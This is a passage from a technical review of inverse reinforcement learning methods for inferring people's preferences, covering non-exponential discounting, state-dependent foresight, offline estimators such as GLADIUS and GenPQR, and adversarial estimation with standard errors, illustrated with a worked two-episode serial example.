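A person who discounts exponentially and makes a plan today will still want to follow it tomorrow, if nothing unexpected happens. But experiments in psychology and economics suggest that hyperbolic discounting often describes people better. It weights a payoff $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$, which falls steeply at first and then more slowly.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate this with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has +30. Going home at any point gives 0. With $k=1$, the full plan is worth

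$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

at the start, so it is better than going home. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so going home is better.

The person's behavior depends on how they deal with this conflict. A resolute planner sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naive planner buys it, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A sophisticated planner foresees the change of mind and never buys it. If someone buys a membership and then goes home, an analyst who assumes exponential discounting and no noise must infer that the reward for buying is at least zero, since nothing good follows the purchase. The true reward for buying is −1.

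The difficulty remains even with the right form of discounting. Skalse and Abate show that the choices of noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated planners determine the reward only up to a generalised form of shaping. In almost any process that must end, some rewards fit the person's choices perfectly but imply different behaviour for a planner who gives the next step a different weight. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the records what the person would do if they discounted exponentially. An app designer might want to know this to help people keep to their plans. The proofs allow any reward, so knowing some of the payoffs from other sources could narrow the possibilities.

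An analyst cannot distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting with the two-episode serial, because it contains only one delay. A hyperbolic reader with $k=1/9$ gives the next episode a weight of 0.9, and so does an exponential reader with a discount factor of 0.9. The analyst needs a longer serial to see whether the weight falls by the same factor with each further episode.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

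Researchers have begun to replace some of these assumptions with more realistic ones, but they cannot do without assumptions altogether. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) explain in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that an analyst can learn nothing useful about people's preferences from their behaviour without assuming something about how they plan. For example, someone who stops following a serial may be choosing well because they dislike it, or choosing badly even though they love it.

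*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) relaxes the assumption that people always look equally far ahead. Its method, SC-AIRL, trains several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that. A separate network, the router, sets the weight of each policy in each state. After training the policies, the researchers fit the router to people's choices by maximum likelihood.

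The data come from two simulated tasks with five actions each. In one, 52 people crossed a road on foot, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The table gives results for episodes held out from training.

| Method | Crossing: accuracy | Crossing: average log-likelihood | Highway: accuracy | Highway: average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.689 | −0.95 | 0.794 | −0.62 |
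| Standard AIRL | 0.549 | −15.67 | 0.629 | −4.42 |
| SC-AIRL, weights fixed within each episode | 0.617 | −1.66 | 0.675 | −1.74 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | −1.58 | 0.718 | −1.51 |

SC-AIRL is a large improvement on standard AIRL, but its likelihoods are only slightly better than the −1.61 scored by giving each of the five actions a probability of 20 per cent. The clone's likelihoods are much better, though SC-AIRL came slightly closer to people's success rates in complete simulated episodes.

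Allowing the weights to change within an episode accounts for only part of the improvement over standard AIRL. It adds 3.0 of the 9.8 percentage points gained in accuracy on the crossing task, and 4.3 of the 8.9 gained on the highway task. Even this part may not reflect foresight that varies with the state, because a router fitted to people's choices could also improve predictions by combining policies that differ for other reasons. If the learned estimates of later rewards were exact, adding up rewards over more steps would not change the best policy, so the inferred depth may partly reflect errors in those estimates.

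Kim and colleagues also compared the inferred depth with questionnaires. More anxious people varied their depth less when crossing the road (a correlation of −0.30), but the relationship was weaker and no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task score. On the highway, more impulsive people increased their depth more when close to the car ahead (a correlation of 0.42 after the same adjustment). However, this measure of depth was only weakly reproducible between training runs. The researchers suggest testing it more directly by putting people under time pressure.

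The learned reward is harder to interpret as preferences. SC-AIRL leaves out AIRL's shaping potential, so with ideal training its reward would be the log-probability reward, which ranks the actions in each state by how often people choose them. On the crossing task, the reward favoured moving up over doing nothing in all ten types of situation the researchers examined, although in six of them people chose to do nothing more often than to move up. This suggests the classifier was far from its optimum.

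### People who are still learning

Someone who is new to a platform may not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, May 2026) develops a theory of this case. In the theory, an observer sees the person's actions, but not the rewards they experience, and tries to infer the reward while the person is still learning it.

What the observer can infer depends on how the person learns. If we know only that the person's average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero, an observer who always predicts the person's previous action will identify good actions almost as well as the person does, but cannot recover the size of the rewards. The proof uses the example of someone who always takes the same action. This person may value only that action or may value all actions equally, and no amount of data can distinguish the two.

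The observer can do better if the person makes logit choices based on estimates that converge to the truth. In that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues infer rewards from the logarithms of the observed action shares. If the person's total error grows no faster than the square root of time, the observer's average error also shrinks to zero. But when actions have later consequences, this method recovers the value of each action rather than its immediate reward, so the observer still has to separate the person's preferences from how they plan ahead.

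Convergence can be slow enough to bias the estimated reward. Suppose readers choose at random whether to read episode 2 until they learn that they like it, and read it 73.1 per cent of the time afterwards. The estimated reward is 0.78 instead of 1 if a fifth of the records come from the learning period, and 0.98 if only 2 per cent do. An analyst can check for this by leaving out each person's earliest choices and refitting the model. The theory has not yet been tested on human data, and it assumes that the observer knows the noise scale.

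### People who do not notice everything

A driver may take a risk without being aware of it. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan with a mental picture of the road that contains only some of the objects on it. These drivers are more likely to use a picture if it leads to a better plan and contains fewer objects. They may also be biased towards noticing or ignoring certain kinds of object.

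In one example, a car has to reach a goal on a road with ice patches and parked cars. Driving on ice makes the car slip sideways with probability 0.4, and hitting a parked car carries a penalty of 100. A driver with full attention avoids the ice, while one with a strong bias to ignore it drives straight across and risks a crash. Standard IRL could account for that risk only by inferring a smaller penalty for crashing. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a warning sign, which would help a driver who had not noticed the ice but not one who did not mind crashing.

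Banerjee and colleagues take the reward as known and estimate the biases by maximum likelihood. Using 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers, they recovered a bias about traffic cones more accurately than one about parked cars. The bias about parked cars has little effect on behaviour because parked cars are so dangerous that even biased drivers usually attend to them. The researchers also applied the method to simulated drivers in scenarios recorded on real roads, but neither test used human choices. Because the method requires a known reward, an analyst cannot use it alone to determine whether an unusual choice comes from attention or from taste.

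### When a wrong model is good enough

A model with the wrong kind of planner can still predict well. The model reproduces the serial's reading rates exactly with any discount factor, so the choice of factor doesn't matter for simulating readers under the current rules. Skalse and Abate likewise distinguish imitation, where the reward only has to produce the right behaviour, from learning what people want, where the reward has to be correct.

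The effects of some changes can also be predicted without knowing the discount factor. If the publisher pays readers a bonus worth 0.3 for reading episode 1, the reading rate rises to 72.7 per cent under any discount factor, because the bonus arrives immediately. If the same bonus is for reading episode 2, its effect at episode 1 depends on the discount factor. The earlier prediction of 70.8 per cent assumed a factor of 0.9, but readers who ignore the future would stay at 66.4 per cent. Predicting the effect of a change that people have to anticipate therefore requires a correct model of foresight, and judging whether the change makes them better off also requires the right reward.

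Behavioural cloning avoids these problems because, as Rawat and Rust note, it does not assume that people's actions are optimal. The choice probabilities it learns already reflect short-sightedness, mistaken beliefs and limited attention, which helps to explain why it predicted the next action so well in the crossing and highway tasks. It can also describe people who are still learning, but only if the state records their experience.

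The clone's prediction stays at 66.4 per cent after the announcement, which is correct for readers who ignore the future and for those who already expected cancellations. If readers differ from the standard model only in their discount factor, the clone's prediction is closer to the truth than the model's 52.3 per cent when that factor is below about 0.46.

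## Alternatives without adversarial training, and measures of uncertainty

AIRL has two practical drawbacks for social scientists, even when people plan as the model assumes. Training requires a way to simulate what would follow the current policy's choices, and it produces a single estimate of the reward with no standard errors. Several newer methods use the same soft Bellman equation but estimate the policy and the reward from a fixed set of records.

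### The problem with fixed data

Every update of AIRL's classifier needs new transitions from the current policy. A fixed dataset of past decisions cannot supply them because it records only what followed the actions people took. An analyst who does not know the transition rule must therefore estimate it. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain warn in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) that the data needed for this can grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

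Another option is to reweight the recorded histories so that they resemble the current policy's. Kang points out that the variance of these weights grows exponentially with the length of the history. Suppose people choose between two options by coin toss, while the policy takes one of them 71.9 per cent of the time. Over 50 steps, the average squared weight is $1.192^{50}$, or about 6,500, so 10,000 recorded histories carry about as much information as one or two from the policy itself. ValueDice, an offline version of GAIL, estimates the ratio of occupancies instead. Kang cites evidence that its gains over a strong behavioural clone came from network design and regularisation, not from this correction.

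### IQ-Learn: from action values to a reward

*IQ-Learn* (2021) avoids simulation by estimating the soft action values $Q$ instead of the reward. Any choice of $Q$ implies a policy through the logit rule. It also implies a reward, which comes from rearranging the soft Bellman equation:

$$r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[V_Q(s')\mid s,a\big],\qquad V_Q(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The paper proves that, for a fixed policy, each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward. The analyst can therefore search over $Q$ alone, by maximising

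$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_Q(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb E[V_Q(s_0)]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tfrac14 r_Q(s_t,a_t)^2\Big].$$

The last term is a penalty on large rewards. The values in the other two terms cancel along each history, leaving the discounted log-likelihood of the choices. Without the penalty, IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning with less weight on later choices.

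Kang shows that adding any function of the state to $Q$ leaves this likelihood unchanged, so only the penalty determines which of the rewards that fit is selected. In the two-episode serial, a very small penalty gives rewards of 0.04 for reading episode 1 and −0.08 for leaving it, and 0.31 and −0.69 for the same choices at episode 2. These rewards reproduce both reading rates. But if the publisher cancels the serial half the time, they predict that 59.9 per cent of readers will start it, compared with a true rate of 52.3 per cent. The penalty favours small rewards, but there is no reason to expect readers' true rewards to be small. Fixing $Q$ at zero for leaving would remove the ambiguity.

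### GLADIUS: adding the anchor to the likelihood

Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain include an anchor in the objective. If $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$ and $r_A(s)$ its known reward, their algorithm, GLADIUS, looks for the $Q$ that minimises

$$\mathbb E_{\text{data}}\Big[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\mathbf 1(a=a_s)\big\{r_A(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[V_Q(s')\mid s,a_s]-Q(s,a_s)\big\}^2\Big].$$

The likelihood determines how far apart the action values in a state are, and the squared Bellman error penalty determines their level. In the serial, leaving leads straight to the end and has a reward of zero, so its penalty is $Q(s,\text{leave})^2$. The likelihood puts the value of reading 0.682 above the value of leaving at episode 1 and 1 above it at episode 2, and the penalty sets the value of leaving to zero.

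Random transitions make the Bellman error harder to estimate, because the formula uses the average value of the next state and each record contains only one next state. If the anchor action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1.313 or to the end, the variance of the next value is 0.431. Even with the correct $Q$, the squared error then averages $0.9^2\times0.431=0.349$ over the recorded transitions instead of zero. More data would not remove this excess, and training could reduce it by wrongly pulling the values of the two next states together. The same problem affects the squared penalty in IQ-Learn.

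GLADIUS corrects this with another function, $\zeta(s,a)$, which it trains by regression to predict the value of the next state. It then subtracts $\gamma^2\{V_Q(s')-\zeta(s,a)\}^2$ from the squared error, which removes the variance. Training alternates between a step that improves $\zeta$ and a step that improves $Q$. The reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\zeta(s,a).$$

If the publisher was already cancelling the serial half the time when the analyst collected the records, the regression averages 1.313 and 0, so $\zeta(1,\text{read})=0.657$. The log-odds of reading episode 1 are then 0.091, and the reward is $0.091-0.9\times0.657=-0.5$, which is correct. AIRL's discriminator would be biased here because it uses only the value of the next state that occurred.

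Kang and colleagues prove that GLADIUS converges to the best solution, even though its objective is not convex. The proof shows that the objective $L$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2\ge c\,(L-L_{\min})$$

for some $c>0$, so the slope can be zero only at the minimum. The error in $Q$ shrinks as $N^{-1/2}$ with the number of transitions and $T^{-1/4}$ with the number of training steps. Halving the training part of the error therefore takes 16 times as many steps. The proof requires a correct anchor and a model that can represent the true $Q$. It also needs technical conditions that very wide neural networks meet if their parameters hardly move during training, which may not hold for the networks analysts use in practice.

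In simulations of Rust's bus problem, including a version with a very large state space, GLADIUS matched or outperformed existing methods. Kang and colleagues go too far in arguing that adversarial methods, which determine the reward only up to shaping, cannot support counterfactuals. Some counterfactuals, such as the effect of a bonus for reading episode 2, have the same answer under every reward that fits, and an analyst can also anchor AIRL.

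GLADIUS estimates the reward without a transition model, but the analyst may need one later. Kang and colleagues explain that if a policy changes only the rewards, the analyst can work out the new behaviour from the recorded transitions. If the policy changes what follows each action, as the cancellation does, the analyst has to model the new transitions.

### One classifier and a few regressions

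An estimator can also handle the likelihood and the Bellman equation one after the other. V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller showed in 1993 that differences in action values can be recovered from choice probabilities, and economists have built two-step estimators on this result ever since. Rawat and Rust think that combining such estimators with machine-learning methods that need no transition model is a promising way to connect the two fields.

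The serial needs only the counts from the 10,000 readers. The log-odds of reading are $\log(6{,}642/3{,}358)=0.682$ at episode 1 and $\log(4{,}856/1{,}786)=1$ at episode 2. Because leaving has a reward of zero and leads to the end, the value of episode 2 is minus the log of the share who leave there, or $-\log(1{,}786/6{,}642)=1.313$. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from the log-odds gives the rewards:

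$$r(1,\text{read})=0.682-0.9\times1.313=-0.5,\qquad r(2,\text{read})=1-0.9\times0=1.$$

One subtraction corrects the static logit's mistake, with no simulated readers and no discriminator.

van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, extend this to large problems and to more general normalisations. The analyst chooses a reference policy $\mu$ and fixes its average reward in each state at $g(s)$. An anchor action is the special case in which $\mu$ always takes that action. Their method, GenPQR, has three steps:

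1. Fit a classifier that predicts the action from the state, and take the logs of its probabilities.
2. Find the function $W$ that satisfies
$$W(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)-g(s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s')\,W(s',a')\,\Big|\,s,a\Big].$$
Start with $W=0$, calculate the right-hand side for every recorded transition, regress the results on $(s,a)$, and repeat with the new $W$.
3. Calculate the reward as $r(s,a)=W(s,a)-\sum_{a'}\mu(a'\mid s)W(s,a')+g(s)$.

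In the serial, $\mu$ always leaves and $g$ is zero. At episode 2, $W$ is the log-probability, which is −0.313 for reading and −1.313 for leaving. At episode 1, $W$ is $-0.409-0.9\times1.313=-1.591$ for reading and −1.091 for leaving, so the difference is again −0.5. A regression estimates averages, so random transitions need no special correction.

The first step can use any method that produces choice probabilities, including AIRL. Van der Laan and colleagues therefore compared AIRL's reward with the reward from applying the regressions to AIRL's policy. Their simulation had five continuous state variables, five actions, deterministic transitions and an anchor action with a reward of zero. The table shows averages over 100 runs with 1,000 training histories each.

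| Method | Squared error of reward | Correlation with true reward | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, then regressions | 0.37 | 0.81 | 4.7 |
| AIRL policy, then regressions | 0.63 | 0.72 | 26.4 |
| DeepPQR | 0.79 | 0.69 | 38.2 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 1.17 | 0.35 | 8.6 |
| AIRL's own reward | 2.17 | −0.01 | 23.8 |
| Log-probability reward | 3.40 | 0.37 | 23.8 |

AIRL's learned reward was unrelated to the true one, but the regressions recovered much of the true reward from AIRL's policy. The AIRL baseline used a state-only reward, which cannot represent preferences between actions, so this result is not evidence against an anchored version. AIRL's policy also predicted held-out choices no better than assigning each of the five actions a 20 per cent probability. The maximum-entropy baseline is also unfair, since the researchers used its action values as the reward, which repeats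 the static logit's mistake.

DeepPQR, an earlier method by Sinong Geng and colleagues, runs its main regression only on transitions in which people took the anchor action. With 200 histories and an anchor that made up 16 per cent of choices, its squared error was 2.60, compared with 0.91 for GenPQR. Replacing the neural networks in the second step with boosted decision trees raised the error in the larger test to 1.07.

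GenPQR also bounds the error in the reward by combining the errors from the classifier and the regressions. The bound multiplies the classifier's error by a factor that grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 for 0.99. The bound is also looser when people rarely take the anchor action, and when some choice probabilities are close to zero, because small errors in those probabilities cause large errors in their logs.

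### When adversarial estimation has standard errors

The serial's rewards are simple functions of observed shares, so their standard errors are easy to calculate. With 10,000 readers, both standard errors are about 0.028. AIRL provides no comparable measure of uncertainty, although a related adversarial method does under certain conditions.

Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation*, use an economic model with a small number of parameters $\theta$ as the generator. They compare $n$ real observations $X_i$, such as whole histories, with $m$ observations $X_{j,\theta}$ simulated from the model, and solve

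$$\min_\theta\max_D\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log D(X_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\log\{1-D(X_{j,\theta})\}.$$

Because the best classifier's log-odds are the log of the likelihood ratio, a classifier flexible enough to learn this ratio gives the estimator all the information in the likelihood, even if nobody can write the likelihood down. Kaji and colleagues prove that in large samples the variance is

$$\Big(1+\frac nm\Big)\frac{I(\theta)^{-1}}{n},$$

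where $I(\theta)^{-1}/n$ is the variance of maximum likelihood, the smallest that a regular estimator can achieve. The factor $1+n/m$ is the price of using simulated data. With 10,000 real and 10,000 simulated readers, the standard errors for the serial's two rewards rise from 0.028 to 0.039, and with 100,000 simulated readers they are 0.029.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- some value of $\theta$ reproduces the true distribution, and no other value fits as well;
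- the classifier approximates the likelihood ratio accurately enough as the sample grows;
- the observations are independent, so one person's whole history can count as an observation but successive steps cannot;
- for each $\theta$ it tries, the analyst trains the classifier almost to its optimum, and then finds the best $\theta$ overall.

If the economic model is wrong, the estimates still converge at the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate, but to the parameters whose simulated data are closest to the real data in Jensen–Shannon divergence.

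A neural AIRL model does not meet these conditions automatically. Its reward network has thousands of parameters, and many settings of them produce the same reward, so the parameters have no single true value. Kaji and colleagues allow a neural network in the classifier, where they need only its predictions, but their economic model has a small, fixed number of parameters. AIRL puts the reward inside the classifier, which compares single transitions. It also trains the policy and classifier together, without either reaching its optimum. Without an anchor, many different rewards may also fit equally well. An analyst could meet the conditions more easily with a few reward weights, an anchor, exact planning and a classifier that compares whole histories.

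Kaji and colleagues calculate standard errors with the bootstrap. They resample the real and simulated observations, repeat the whole estimation, and measure how much the estimates vary. In a simple test with 300 real and 300 simulated observations, this gave scaled standard errors of 2.29 with a logistic classifier and 2.52 with a neural network, close to the theoretical 2.45.

An analyst could resample people and retrain AIRL in the same way. One run took 5.1 hours on the Shanghai taxi data, so 200 repetitions would take about six weeks. The resulting intervals would also mix sampling error with differences between training runs, and no theorem guarantees that they would have the right coverage.

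### Debiased inference

*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, by the three researchers who developed GenPQR, provides confidence intervals for flexible models. It focuses on quantities calculated from the reward, such as the value of a policy, and examines what an analyst needs to know to estimate them.

We can compare two policies under the current rules without knowing the true reward. In the serial example, always finishing both episodes gives a total reward of $-0.5+0.9\times1=0.4$, and leaving at once gives 0. With the log-probability reward, the totals are −0.691 and −1.091 respectively, so the difference is still 0.4. Every reward that fits the choices gives this same difference, so the difference is correct even if the anchor is wrong. With 10,000 readers, the standard error of the difference is about 0.022.

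In larger problems, the analyst estimates the choice probabilities and transitions with flexible models. These models smooth the data, which introduces errors that can shrink more slowly than sampling error and make ordinary confidence intervals misleading. Debiased inference estimates how much each recorded history influences the final answer and adds the average of these influences as a correction. This cancels the leading errors and leaves terms that involve products of errors. If two estimates are each off by 0.05, for example, the product of their errors is only 0.0025.

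The researchers derive such estimators for the values of given policies, the value people would obtain if they planned again with fewer options, and coefficients that summarise an anchored reward. They prove that the resulting confidence intervals are valid in large samples and that no regular estimator is more precise. The theory assumes independent histories, transition rules that do not change over time, logit choices, a known discount factor, and a minimum probability for every action in every state.

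The intervals do not account for errors in these assumptions or in the anchor. With the reward for leaving fixed at zero, the 95 per cent interval for the reward of episode 1 is −0.55 to −0.45. For the readers who are annoyed at leaving episode 2, the true reward is −0.05, far outside the interval. Data from more readers would narrow the interval but not make it more accurate.

### Reasons to keep adversarial training

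GLADIUS and GenPQR also work with continuous states, and GenPQR extends to continuous actions, so a large state space alone is not a reason to prefer AIRL. Adversarial training is more useful when the analyst has a good simulator and few records. The fixed-data methods can learn only about situations that people reached, while AIRL can also train its policy in other situations through simulation, as it did in Shanghai.

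The case for adversarial training is clearer when the analyst can simulate people but cannot calculate the probability of their choices. Kaji and colleagues give the example of workers who choose between two sectors in each of two periods. Each worker knows both wages, but the analyst sees only the wage in the chosen sector. If the unobserved part of wages persists over time, the likelihood becomes intractable, while simulating workers is still easy. AIRL's discriminator does not help here because it requires the probability of each action given what the analyst sees. The analyst can instead use a classifier that compares complete real and simulated histories, which does not require that probability.

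Such a classifier also reduces the need to decide which features of a history to match. Using their first hand-picked list of features for the two-sector model, which left out the product of the two wages, Kaji and colleagues could not determine how persistent the wage shocks were. They could with a small neural network that received only the raw wages and choices. In another test, they gradually added features to the simulated method of moments, the standard way of matching features in economics. With eleven features, its standard error was eight times that of maximum likelihood, compared with three times for the adversarial estimator.

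Kaji and colleagues also applied their method to a model of how elderly people save, in which people differ in gender, age, health and permanent income. The standard explanations are that people save in case they live long, to pay medical bills, or to leave money to their heirs. Mariacristina De Nardi and colleagues had already studied this question with a similar model. When Kaji and colleagues gave the classifier data on gender and changes in health as well, they found that the wish to leave money to heirs was an important reason to save at every level of wealth, not only among the rich.
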